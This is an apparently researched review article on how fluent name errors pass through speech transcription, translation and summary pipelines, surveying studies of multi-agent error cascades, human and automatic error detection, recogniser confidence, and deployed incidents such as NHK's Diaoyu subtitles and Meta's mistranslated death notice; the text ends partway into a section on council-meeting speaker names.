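The later checks mostly flagged figures that earlier checks had already flagged. All three together flagged 76.9%, just 1.5 percentage points more than the first alone, so 23.1% of the figures escaped every check. That is more than twice the 10.6% predicted by the formula, which would be right if each rate described only the errors that had escaped the earlier checks. The share in the final reports was lower, at 16.2%, probably because agents also dropped some figures that no check had flagged.

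The first check's contribution to the improvement is less clear. Although it flagged 75.4% of the false figures, 70.2% were still in the Analyst's output. The large drop, to 24.6% in the Writer's output, came after the second check. The Analyst may have ignored many corrections until the second check repeated them, or it may have quoted the rejected figures next to the correct ones, and the count included them as errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar measurement problem in a travel-planning system with a planted wrong destination. When agents pointed out another agent's mistake, the automatic judge counted the mistake against them.

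The agents also left corrections incomplete in 87 of 266 cases, removing a false figure without adding the right one. These gaps help explain why the pipeline with the most accurate reports had the lowest consistency score. The scoring model had no access to the filings, so a smooth report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a figure missing.

The results may not carry over to names. A program can easily compare $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion, but it would need more information to accept "Vilna" for Vilnius and reject "Kansas" for Kaunas. The program in the experiments also had reference values, which a company transcribing its own meetings would usually lack. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old and small, and stronger models might follow corrections more reliably.

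### When later agents correct earlier ones

Some chains do improve as they go along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models write in turn about topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Unlike the agents in the financial pipeline, each model saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. In the three-model chains, an automatic hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

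Part of that fall came from the choice of models. The published averages match a design in which GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B, which had the lower score, always wrote third. When the researchers changed the order, chains ending with Llama finished at 0.263–0.271 and chains ending with GPT-5.3 at 0.326–0.338. Even the higher scores are below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it wrote first, so revision also seems to have helped.

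The researchers also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4% and deleted 11.4%. Another 21.3% remained as false as before, and 7.3% became worse. Some of the improvement therefore came from weakening or deleting claims. Factual accuracy, which the team scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

These corrections drew on general knowledge, which covers photosynthesis but not who approved a transfer at a company meeting. The planned experiments also included planted errors and chains of five and seven models, which would have been closer to the present question, but the paper reports no results for them.

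A model may follow an earlier model's mistake even when it has the right evidence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether five models could answer questions from evidence such as retrieved passages, then gave them the same evidence together with another model's answer. The models had answered correctly on their own in 2,667 cases, and they changed to a wrong answer in 297 of these, or 11.1%. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and question set.

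The researchers examined 82 of these changes, and in 77 the second model had adopted the first model's specific wrong answer. In a further test, they reversed the messages' conclusions without changing the evidence, and accuracy rose or fell accordingly. The models often cited the right evidence in their reasoning and still gave the wrong answer.

Simple precautions did not solve the problem. The models were just as likely to change their answers when the message was labeled "unverified tool output". It did not help to tell them to prioritize the evidence or to let them answer before reading the message. The most effective precaution was telling a model exactly where the mistake was, but that requires someone to have found it already.

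Messages from the first model also helped, particularly when the second would have failed without them. With the evidence available, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The study tested short answers and database queries, not summaries, but it suggests that giving a summariser the recording as well as the transcript might not be enough. If the transcript has "O'Leary", the summariser could recognise "Oyelaran" in the recording and still write "O'Leary".

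Where an error enters also affects how much harm it does. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six arrangements of agents, including chains, debates and groups that voted on the answer. Accuracy on questions that needed several documents fell by about 2–4 percentage points on average when the error was in one agent's input, and by 16–27 points when it was in the input that the agents shared. The largest of the three Qwen models tested was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost 21–33 points when the shared input contained an error.

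A misheard name is usually an error in the shared input. If separate agents write the minutes, list the action items and draft the follow-up email from one transcript, all three will receive the misheard "O'Leary". Their agreement would then look like confirmation, although it came from the same mistake.

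## Can people spot a fluent error without the source?

Organisations that use AI transcripts in sensitive work often rely on a person to catch the errors. According to Harrington and colleagues, public bodies widely accept that someone must check AI output in fields such as policing and healthcare. That person may have only the final text, or the recording as well. The experiments below tested both situations, mostly with errors other than wrong names.

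### Trust after a bad translation

Much of the concern about fluent errors goes back to a small survey, which found that bad grammar reduced trust in a translation system more than wrong meaning did. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, had 89 people in the United States read five machine-translated news passages. Everyone read the same good translations except for the fourth passage, where one group read another good translation, a second read an ungrammatical one and a third read a fluent but misleading one. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the system, then read a human translation and rated their trust again.

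Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the ungrammatical passage. The misleading passage lowered it by only 0.21, a change that did not differ significantly from the control group's. Martindale and Carpuat had predicted that misleading translations would reduce trust more than ungrammatical ones. Trust in the misleading passage itself changed little when participants saw the correct human translation, averaging 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

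The survey was a pilot with one example of each kind of error. The groups also differed from the start, since 57% of those who read the misleading passage already had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of those who read the ungrammatical one. Nobody checked whether participants had understood the human translation, so some may never have realised that the machine translation had misled them. Someone reading without the source is in a worse position, because they never see a correct version.

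### Choosing between two pictures

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment on whether people notice errors and whether the errors affect their decisions. The participants, 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find a lost item. For each of four messages, they saw the Spanish and an English translation, and said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish, rated their confidence and found out whether they were right.

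The first and last translations were correct. The second and third contained one type of error, which the researchers assigned to each visitor at random.

| Type of error | What the Spanish meant | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency error that did not affect the choice | I looked at the children's books in the library room | "I looked at the children's bros in the library room" |
| Adequacy error that did not affect the choice | I went up to the third floor | "Take it to the third floor" |
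| Adequacy error that pointed to the wrong picture | I sat in the seat at the front of the auditorium | "I sat in the seat at the front of the classroom" |

Some translations appeared in both adequacy categories, paired with different pictures. "There were several girls in glasses", a mistranslation of a sentence about small screens, did no harm when the right picture showed screens with women in glasses on them, but it misled people when only the wrong picture included a girl in glasses. The harm from a wrong name likewise depends on what the reader has to decide.

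In the next table, "noticed" means that a group rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Chose worse after misleading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row is the most reliable, with more than 100 visitors for each type of error. Only 36 visitors were highly proficient, or about 12 per type, so the evidence for their success comes from few people. The 63 with no Spanish are also a small sample, and some of them may have noticed errors without shifting the group's ratings enough to detect. It is still surprising that the group did not react to "bros", because native English speakers had identified these sentences as disfluent in the researchers' earlier test. But those testers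 were rating the English, while the visitors were judging a translation from a language they could not read.

In the researchers' statistical model, misleading errors cut the odds of picking the right picture to about a ninth ($e^{-2.18}\approx0.11$). Someone who would choose correctly 90% of the time with a good translation would do so about half the time with a misleading one. Participants' confidence did not differ detectably between error types, so it could not be used to tell which choices were wrong.

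Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors without much Spanish relied on faulty translations because they couldn't check them, not because they trusted them. These visitors were less confident than those fluent in Spanish. Visitors misled by a translation were also more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who couldn't read Spanish well. The explanation is plausible, though the task left little alternative to relying on the translation, since everyone had to pick a picture and nobody could ask the speaker what she meant. Someone reading a meeting summary can often ask a colleague, but first needs a reason to doubt the text.

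Finding out about a mistake did affect trust. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system again averaged 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after misleading adequacy errors and 3.00 after harmless ones. The differences are small, but they suggest that wrong meaning reduced trust somewhat here, and hardly at all in Martindale and Carpuat's survey, because these visitors learned immediately that they had chosen the wrong picture. A reader whose summary says "Kansas" instead of "Kaunas" may not learn of the error until the equipment fails to arrive.

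Unlike a reader without the source, the museum visitors could still see the Spanish on the screen. Even someone who knew no Spanish could have seen "auditorio" and questioned the translation "classroom". Names are often even easier to compare because many look the same in both languages. But comparing the two texts only exposes errors that the translator introduced, not those already in the transcript.

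### Professional translators with whole documents

Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, were much more optimistic, judging that a reader could detect 98% of translation errors from the translation alone. Four professional translators, all native speakers of Brazilian Portuguese, assessed machine translations of English travel reviews and help pages from eBay. They rated individual sentences but could see the whole document. They first worked with only the Portuguese, then repeated the task a week later with the English beside it.

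The two passes produced similar results. In texts from a single translation system, the translators marked an average of 24 errors without the English source and 29 with it. When they compared two systems, they marked 43 errors in the weaker system's output on both passes. In the stronger system's output, they marked 15 on the first pass and 13 on the second. So they could tell which system was better without seeing the source.

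The 98% comes from a separate analysis, in which Picinini and Castilho sorted the reported errors by whether someone could detect them from the Portuguese alone. They classed 325 of 333 as detectable, including 143 of the 149 major errors. These are errors a reader could notice, and any particular reader may notice fewer. In the same set of texts, one translator marked 6 errors without the English and 17 with it, while another marked 46 without it and 48 with it.

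The 333 errors probably include duplicates. The number of major errors matches the combined total for the four translators' second pass, which suggests that each error was counted once for each translator who marked it. One translator marked nearly half of all the errors in that pass, so the 98% depends heavily on that person's standards.

Context exposed many of the errors. Portuguese has different words for the wall of a room, a wall around a property and a defensive wall, and one system used all three for the Great Wall of China. The translation of a help page about buying "as a guest" used "hóspede", a valid word for a hotel guest that makes no sense on a shopping site.

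Other errors could not be detected from the Portuguese alone. The translation of "Find guest order details" dropped the word "details". Another translation left out a sentence telling buyers they needed an account to bid in an auction. "Pan cake places" became a reference to cake, and a mountain ridge that a reviewer had called "steep" became "incredible".

### What these results imply for a wrong name

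The last of these errors is the most like a fluent entity substitution. "Incredible" has the same grammatical role as "steep", suits a travel review and contradicts nothing around it. A wrong name in a short summary usually has the same properties. In a full transcript, a wrong name may be more like "hóspede", because there is more surrounding text that could contradict it, as the van from Vilnius contradicts "Kansas".

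The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence that readers can detect swapped names. It is an average over many kinds of error, and none of the paper's examples is a swapped name. If the texts had contained ten more errors, all of them wrong names that no reader could detect, the overall share of detectable errors would have fallen only from 98% to 95%.

The museum experiment does not contradict the figure either. Picinini and Castilho counted errors that were detectable in principle, and their translators had professional experience and whole documents, whereas the museum researchers counted only what visitors noticed in isolated sentences. The two studies suggest that a reader without the source will catch a wrong name when something else in the text conflicts with it, or when the reader already knows the right name. Neither study measured how often readers catch wrong names in these ways.

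Inconsistent wording can help readers spot an error without the source. The three words for "wall" revealed the error, and a transcript that switched between "Oyelaran" and "O'Leary" might do the same.

Knowledge of the subject can also help. Picinini and Castilho describe a 2014 experiment by Lane Schwartz in which a subject expert, reading only the translation, confidently corrected 87% of the sentences. A bilingual check found 96% of those corrections appropriate. A colleague who knows the staff has a similar advantage, but summaries often go to people who do not know the attendees.

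### Checking a transcript against the recording

A reviewer may miss a wrong name even with the recording to check against. Lauren Harrington and James Tompkinson presented a pilot study in 2026 in which people reviewed AI transcripts of interviews. Harrington and colleagues report that the reviewers missed errors even though the audio was good. Wrong place names and pronouns were particularly difficult, and fewer than half of the participants corrected them. The brief account does not separate place names that made sense in context from those that did not, so the correction rate for fluent substitutions could be higher or lower.

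Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, gives an example from what may be the same experiment. The recogniser turned a speaker's denial, "But yeah, no", into an acknowledgement, "Yeah I know". Only 40% of participants corrected the error. Harrington expects errors that fit both the grammar and the sound to be the hardest to spot.

Adding reviewers would reduce the number of errors but probably not eliminate them. If each reviewer corrected half of the wrong place names, and their misses were independent, two reviewers would leave a quarter of the errors and three would leave an eighth. They would probably leave more than that, because they would all read the same plausible name while listening to the same sounds, and so would tend to miss the same errors.

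One likely reason for the misses is priming, in which reading a word makes a listener expect it and then hear it. Harrington explains that listeners combine the sounds with what they know about the context, and rely more on context when the sound is unclear. A speech recogniser similarly combines the audio with its prior. Listeners probably already expect "Kansas" more than "Kaunas", and reading "Kansas" in a transcript strengthens that expectation.

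Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, tested priming with indistinct recordings of the kind police use as evidence. Listeners readily heard words that a transcript suggested, without realising it had influenced them, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had heard correctly. Asking reviewers how sure they are of a name may therefore not reveal whether it is wrong.

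It is less certain how strongly priming affects people who review clear recordings. The York reviewers could have missed errors through inattention rather than priming, and Harrington and colleagues call for more research. Their experience suggests that expertise is not enough to prevent missed errors. The three linguists took turns correcting the recogniser's output to make correct transcripts for their study. Despite extensive phonetic training, they missed several errors in the early rounds and needed several drafts of each transcript.

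If priming is the cause, names that sound alike should be the hardest to check. "Kansas" and "Kaunas" share most of their sounds, so a listener could easily hear whichever one is printed. "Mr Muhammadi", which one system produced for "Mr Allister", should stand out as soon as someone plays the recording.

Forensic experts reduce the risk by first writing an independent transcript without seeing the suggested wording or any information about the case. They learn relevant details only later, usually after several drafts. Harrington describes a recording in which police believed they heard a conversation about quantities of drugs. An independent transcript showed that the speakers were discussing how much weight they could lift at the gym. The method is slow, and indistinct recordings take experts 60 to 100 times as long to transcribe as to play. A faster version for meetings would have a reviewer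 write down only the names before seeing the machine's transcript, but none of these studies tested that.

Live correction is quicker, but it leaves most of the errors in place. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had 20 groups of three people correct a German transcript while a ten-minute science video played. The speaker was a professional with clear pronunciation. Every group improved the transcript, and the average word error rate fell from 9.3% to 6.2%, or from about 128 errors to about 86 in a text of 1,381 words.

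The video never paused, so reviewers with more time should do better. Word error rate may also understate the benefit, since Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to correct the errors that most affected comprehension. That tendency does not help with a fluent wrong name, because the sentence is still easy to understand.

Many of the editors also lost track of what the speaker was saying. Of the 56 who commented on this, 33 could not follow the content at all. On average, editors answered 4 questions about the video correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who only watched it. Someone concentrating on individual words may miss the context that would show a name to be wrong.

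All of this assumes that someone reviews the text. In the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), which the witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct, the linguist Kate Haworth described how one police force handled interview transcripts written by its own typists. The typists signed a statement that each transcript was accurate and sent the transcript to an officer with a note asking for a check. The officers believed that the signed statement made the typists responsible, so they left the transcript alone. Haworth said there was a real possibility that nobody in that force was checking the transcripts.

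## Can machines spot a fluent error?

Software can check every transcript, translation and summary, but few organisations could afford to pay people to do the same. The errors it can find depend on what it compares the text with. The table shows this for the summary in the running example, "O'Leary aprobó el traslado a Kansas" ("O'Leary approved the transfer to Kansas").

| What the checker sees besides the summary | Names it finds there | Result |
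|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | The sentence reads well |
| The Spanish translation | O'Leary, Kansas | The summary matches |
| The English transcript | O'Leary, Kansas | The summary matches |
| The recording | Oyelaran, Kaunas, if it hears them correctly | Both names are wrong |

A summary can therefore match its input perfectly and still misreport the speech. The van from Vilnius is the one clue that the transcript is wrong, but an ordinary faithfulness check would miss it, because the check tests only whether the summary follows from the transcript.

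### Reading the output alone

In *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), language models rewrote news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh, adding invented details, contradictions or distorted context. Speech synthesisers read the originals and the altered versions aloud, and recognisers transcribed the recordings. Detectors then had to pick out the altered versions without the originals for comparison. Audio gave them no access to the source either, because the synthesisers had read out the altered text.

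Classifiers that the team trained for the task did well. One of them, mDeBERTa, had F1 scores of 0.84–0.89 on the written articles and 0.83–0.87 on the transcripts, averaged over altered and unaltered articles.

Part of this success came from recognising machine-written style, since people had written all the true articles in the training data and language models all the false ones. When a model rewrote 290 true Russian articles without changing the facts, the share that mDeBERTa flagged rose from 22% to 59%, and the share flagged by another classifier, ReMBERT, rose from 35% to 100%. In a pipeline, where a machine writes every summary, a classifier like ReMBERT would flag nearly all of them.

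The two classifiers flagged 96% and 100% of a set of fake news stories that people had written, so style was not the only signal. But Aristombayeva and colleagues acknowledge that the fake stories also differed from the true articles in source and style of language. Writing "O'Leary" instead of "Oyelaran" changes neither the source nor the style.

General-purpose models did much worse without training. Of five that can process both audio and text, only Gemma 3n clearly beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer. It scored 0.58–0.63 on transcripts, compared with 0.40–0.42 for that strategy.

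The study can't show whether audio or transcripts work better. All of Qwen2.5-Omni's usable answers in both Kazakh tests were "unaltered", so its accuracy largely reflected how many of the articles were unaltered. It was right about 83% of the recordings, where 85% of the articles were unaltered, and 28% of the transcripts, where 28% were.

### Translation scores and swapped names

Automatic translation scores compare a translation with the text the translator received, with a human translation, or with both. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) showed in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that COMET, then a leading score, was not sensitive enough to names. They changed one item at a time in human translations and measured how far the score fell, using 100 machine translations of the same sentence for comparison. From German into English, replacing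 an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.320 on average, compared with 0.122 for a name and 0.064 for a number. The gap remained when they used human translations for comparison.

This weakness could affect which translation a system chose. When Amrhein and Sennrich used COMET to pick the best of 100 candidate translations, 7.2% of numbers were wrong with one version of COMET and 16.6% with another. When they used two older scores based on overlapping words or characters, 4.4% and 4.6% were wrong. Retraining COMET on about 61,000 examples with planted errors reduced the problem but did not remove it.

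Newer scores seem to handle names better. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested several on translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. It left each machine translation unchanged but swapped names in the human translation used for comparison. The swap should not raise the machine translation's score, and the table shows how often it did.

| Score | Score rose with few names swapped | Score rose with many names swapped |
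|---|---|---|
| chrF | 100% | 96% |
| BERTScore | 98% | 92% |
| UniTE | 77% | 39% |
| xCOMET | 38% | 9% |
| MetricX | 30% | 12% |

The chrF results suggest a problem with the test. chrF counts shared character sequences, and it rose by an average of 43 points out of 100 across all levels of swapping. A wrong name should not increase a translation's overlap with one that has the right name. A likely explanation is that the altered human translations were also closer to the machine translations in their other wording. If so, the xCOMET and MetricX scores reflected both the wrong name and a better match elsewhere, and the 38% and 30% figures are too high as estimates of how often these metrics miss a single wrong name.

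Kim and colleagues argue for checking a doubtful human translation against the source text when scoring. That is sensible for written documents, but in a speech pipeline it could hide errors in the transcript. If the transcript and the machine translation both have "Kansas", and only a human translation made from the recording has "Kaunas", scoring against the transcript would count the wrong city as correct.

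The system with the best COMET score may not be the best at translating names, as in the SemEval-2025 competition described earlier. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) compared how well language models translate questions from English into Korean. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest COMET score, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest score for translating names. Human reviewers found wrong names in 266 of 650 translations.

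### Checking a summary against a text

Language models can find many errors in a summary when they have the source text. *LongNovel* (2026) tested this with summaries of Chinese and English fiction. Some summaries contained mistakes that language models had made on their own, and others contained planted errors, such as a wrong character, a wrong number or events in the wrong order. The checkers read each summary along with 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the story.

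The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries a model rejects and the share of sound ones it accepts, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 58.0% |

A majority vote among the top three models scored 82% on the longest texts, no better than DeepSeek alone. There were only 100 summaries at that length, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly eight points.

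Some errors were much easier to find than others. GPT-5.2 correctly identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. Wrong entities, which in this test include two characters with their roles reversed, were generally harder to find than wrong numbers but easier than errors in the order of events.

All these errors arose in the summary, so the checker could find them by comparing the summary with a correct text. If a name were already wrong in the transcript, the checker would find no such mismatch.

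Comparing lists of names is a simpler method, but it has a further weakness. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, describe a score in which software lists the names in the source text ($I$), a summary written by a person ($R$) and the machine's summary ($G$), then counts how many names the lists share.

Suppose Brandt requested the transfer to Kaunas and Oyelaran approved it. The source text mentions Oyelaran, Brandt, Kaunas and Vilnius, while both summaries mention all but Vilnius. Let $n_{IG}$ be the number of names that $I$ and $G$ share, and so on. The five parts of the score are as follows.

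| Part | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| $a$: names in all three texts | $3n_{IRG}/(n_I+n_R+n_G)$ | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| $b$: names in both summaries | $2n_{RG}/(n_R+n_G)$ | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| $c$: names only in the machine's summary | $(n_G-n_{RG}-n_{IG}+n_{IRG})/n_G$ | 0/3 = 0.00 |
| $d$: excess focus on the source's names | $2n_{IG}/(n_I+n_G)$ | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| $f$: names the machine lost | $(n_R-n_{IR}+n_{IRG})/(n_R+n_G)$ | 3/6 = 0.50 |

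The score rewards $a$ and $b$ and penalises the rest:

$$\frac{e^{a}+e^{b}}{e^{a}+e^{b}+e^{c}+e^{d}+e^{f}}\approx 0.51.$$

Now suppose the machine's summary has Brandt approving the transfer and Oyelaran requesting it. The summary still contains the same names, so every count is the same and the score is still 0.51.

The score falls to 0.45 when the summary has "O'Leary" instead of "Oyelaran", but only if the list of source names is right. It returns to 0.51 if the source text is a transcript containing "O'Leary" and the writer of the other summary also worked from that transcript.

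Katwe and colleagues score who did what separately, which could catch the swap between Brandt and Oyelaran. However, their score counts two statements as the same if their meanings are similar enough, and statements that differ in one name may pass that test.

Another problem with the name score is that a perfect summary gets only 0.51, partly because the penalty for lost names is higher when the summary keeps the names. The published formula cannot produce a score above 0.64, yet one of the paper's example summaries has a name score of 0.92.

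Across 1,600 summaries, the name score had a correlation of only 0.058 with human ratings of factual consistency, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so it is a poor way to decide which individual summaries need correcting.

### Listening to the recording

A checker with the recording has the information it needs, but it may still misrecognize the name. *SpeechQE* (Han, Duh and Carpuat, 2024) compared two approaches to quality estimation, which means judging a translation without a correct one for reference, in this case for speech translation. One checker transcribed the recording and compared the translation with its own transcript. The other processed the audio directly.

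In one example, a Spanish speaker said that Carpanedo had competed in two individual races at the championship. A version of Whisper translated this as "Calpaniado participated in two individual races of the camp". The transcribing checker used another version of Whisper, which also wrote "Calpaniado" and transcribed "campeonato" (championship) as "campamento" (camp). This checker scored the translation 0.932 out of 1. The direct checker scored it 0.497 and marked "Calpaniado" and "camp" as major errors. A score calculated from the correct transcript and a human translation was 0.611.

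The transcribing checker marked "camp" as a minor error, but it could not report the wrong name because its own transcript agreed with the translation. The direct checker was not fully independent either, since it used the audio-processing part of the same Whisper model that had produced the translation. A checker can therefore share a component with the system it checks without repeating that system's error.

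The example makes direct checking look better than it was overall. On translations of conference talks, the direct checker's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.509, compared with 0.503 for the best transcribing checker. The transcribing approach was slightly better at locating errors, with an F1 score of 0.485 against 0.467, although another automatic system produced the reference answers for that test. Faulty transcripts clearly made checking less reliable. One text-based checker's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.580 with correct transcripts to 0.486 with automatic ones.

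A checker can expose an error without recognising the right name, because any disagreement with the pipeline is a warning. Its usefulness depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the pipeline. Suppose a pipeline gets 10 names in 100 wrong, a second recogniser also gets 10 wrong, and a program flags every name on which they differ. If the second recogniser repeats six of the pipeline's errors, the program finds four errors, misses six and raises four false alarms. If the two systems' errors were independent, they would both get about one of the same names wrong, so the program would find at least nine errors and raise nine false alarms.

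The two recognisers are unlikely to make independent errors, because both process the same unclear audio and probably have similar priors. Showing the checker the pipeline's text first could lead it to repeat more of the pipeline's errors, much as reading a name can prime a human listener to hear it.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that uses models from different developers to try to reduce shared errors. Xie and Ni argue that a model checking its own work can repeat the bias that caused the error. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus extracts claims from a news summary, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat check them against the original article, Wikipedia and web searches.

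Varied evidence is more useful than varied models for catching a misheard name. If a transcript contains "O'Leary" instead of the correct name, two unrelated models that read it will both find "O'Leary". Web searches could help check a politician's name, but they are unlikely to reveal who approved a transfer at a private meeting.

### The recogniser's own confidence

A recogniser already assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, so a pipeline could flag doubtful names with almost no extra computation. This would work if the recogniser gave "Kansas" 48% and "Kaunas" 41%, but not if it gave the wrong name a high probability.

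*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) examines confident errors that a version of Whisper makes on recordings with added noise. It defines a piece of text as overconfident if it is wrong but has a probability of at least 0.7. The "Kansas" error in the earlier calculation, with a probability of about 95%, would be overconfident, and a system that flagged text below 0.7 would miss it.

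A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 95% of the words it gives a 95% probability are right. A recogniser that is well calibrated on general speech may still be poorly calibrated at a particular company. In the example, the recogniser gave "Kansas" a 95% probability because the word is so common in general English, even though the sound alone favoured "Kaunas" by 50 to 1. At a company whose employees mention the two places equally often, "Kansas" would be right only about 2% of the time.

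Splitting words into pieces can also hide a recogniser's uncertainty. Suppose a recogniser writes a name in three pieces with probabilities of 0.50, 0.99 and 0.99. The first piece was uncertain, but once it was in place, the other two were almost fully predictable. The average of 0.83 looks safe, so the lowest value, 0.50, is a better warning.

Training can improve confidence estimates. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, trained Whisper to estimate from a recording and a transcript how likely each word was to be right. The smallest version performed about as well as a strong purpose-built estimator on familiar data and better on eight other sets of recordings. The large version was much better on all of them.

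Neither study measured calibration on names separately. Names make up so little of most speech that an estimator could do well overall and still give wrong names high confidence. A direct test would collect the names that a recogniser gave at least 90% confidence and count how many were right, preferably using recordings from the organisation that planned to rely on it.

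## What incidents and audits of deployed systems show

The evidence from deployed systems consists of a few incidents reported in the news and a small number of audits. None of them follows a misheard name through transcription, translation and summary, but several cover part of that chain.

### A disputed name in live subtitles

In February 2025, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, shut down a subtitling service that had used the Chinese name, the Diaoyu Islands, for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China also claims. *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a Jiji news agency report in the AI Incident Database, describes a short pipeline in which English subtitles came from the audio of NHK's international channel and Google's translation system converted them into other languages during the broadcast.

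On 10 February, the channel reported China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. An employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles mentioned the "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and Japanese control of the Diaoyu Islands. NHK ended the service the same day. *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), another news report, adds that NHK checked the previous week's subtitles and had already found similar errors from the past four days. Viewers had seen a notice that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete, but the notice couldn't identify which names might be wrong.

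News reports disagree about how many languages the service offers. Jiji gives ten, while the Yomiuri newspaper's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025) gives nine. The difference probably comes from counting Chinese once or twice. *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022), from the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union, lists nine languages, with Chinese in both simplified and traditional characters, which makes ten versions.

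The error is a borderline case because a fluent entity substitution has to name a different entity. Both names refer to the same islands, and a Chinese viewer would have known which islands the subtitles meant. In that respect, "Diaoyu" is like "Vilna" for Vilnius. The translation system probably chose "Diaoyu" because it is common in Chinese text, and using the common name is sensible for most places. But the choice between these two names also suggests a position on who owns the islands, and the subtitles changed the position that NHK's wording implied.

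A program that accepts "Vilna" would accept "Diaoyu" for the same reason. To catch the error, it would need a list of the names NHK wanted to use.

NHK's staff had good reason to be alert to this name. Six months earlier, NHK's president had apologised after a newscaster on its Chinese-language news called the islands Chinese territory (The Japan Times, 2024). A wrong name for a less sensitive place might have stayed in the subtitles much longer.

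### A death attached to the wrong person

In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute in Kannada to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta's automatic English translation announced his death instead. It began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday" and then went on to describe the actress. CNN's Orie writes in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death* that the post was on Instagram, while NDTV's *Meta Apologises After Facebook's Auto-Translation Declared Siddaramaiah Dead* places the error on Facebook.

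The translation attached the death to the wrong person, much like the "wrong linking" errors in dialogue summaries. It did not substitute one entity for another, because both names were in the original. The full sentence was garbled, so a careful reader might have suspected a problem, but its first six words read well on their own. A summariser that shortened the translation to its apparent main point could have kept only those words, producing a fluent but false report.

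Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. But Orie found that the translation was still wrong the next day, when it described the dead actress as paying her last respects.

Siddaramaiah complained that Facebook often shows translations by default and that authors can't switch them off. Readers can select "See original", but this is little help to those who don't know Kannada. His office also warned Meta that many users might not realise they were reading a translation.

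### An arrest over a greeting

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker on suspicion of incitement because Facebook had mistranslated his post. He had written "Good morning" in Arabic, and the translation turned it into a call for violence. A police spokeswoman confirmed that the arrest was a mistake and that the man had been released (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*).

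The newspaper *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police would neither confirm nor deny the newspaper's account. The linguistics blog Language Log quotes *Haaretz* as reporting that the post was translated as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

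The error changed a greeting rather than a name, but it shows how context can make a wrong translation more convincing. The man's post included a photograph of him beside a bulldozer, which seemed to support the false translation because attackers had used bulldozers before. In the running example, by contrast, the van from Vilnius casts doubt on "Kansas". Police discovered the mistake only when they questioned the man.

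### Speakers' names in council meetings

The most detailed figures on wrong names come from *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026), a study of recordings from more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities. Whisper transcribed the speech, and another program separated the speakers by voice and gave each one a number. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then tried to work out the speakers' names from clues in each transcript, such as people introducing themselves.

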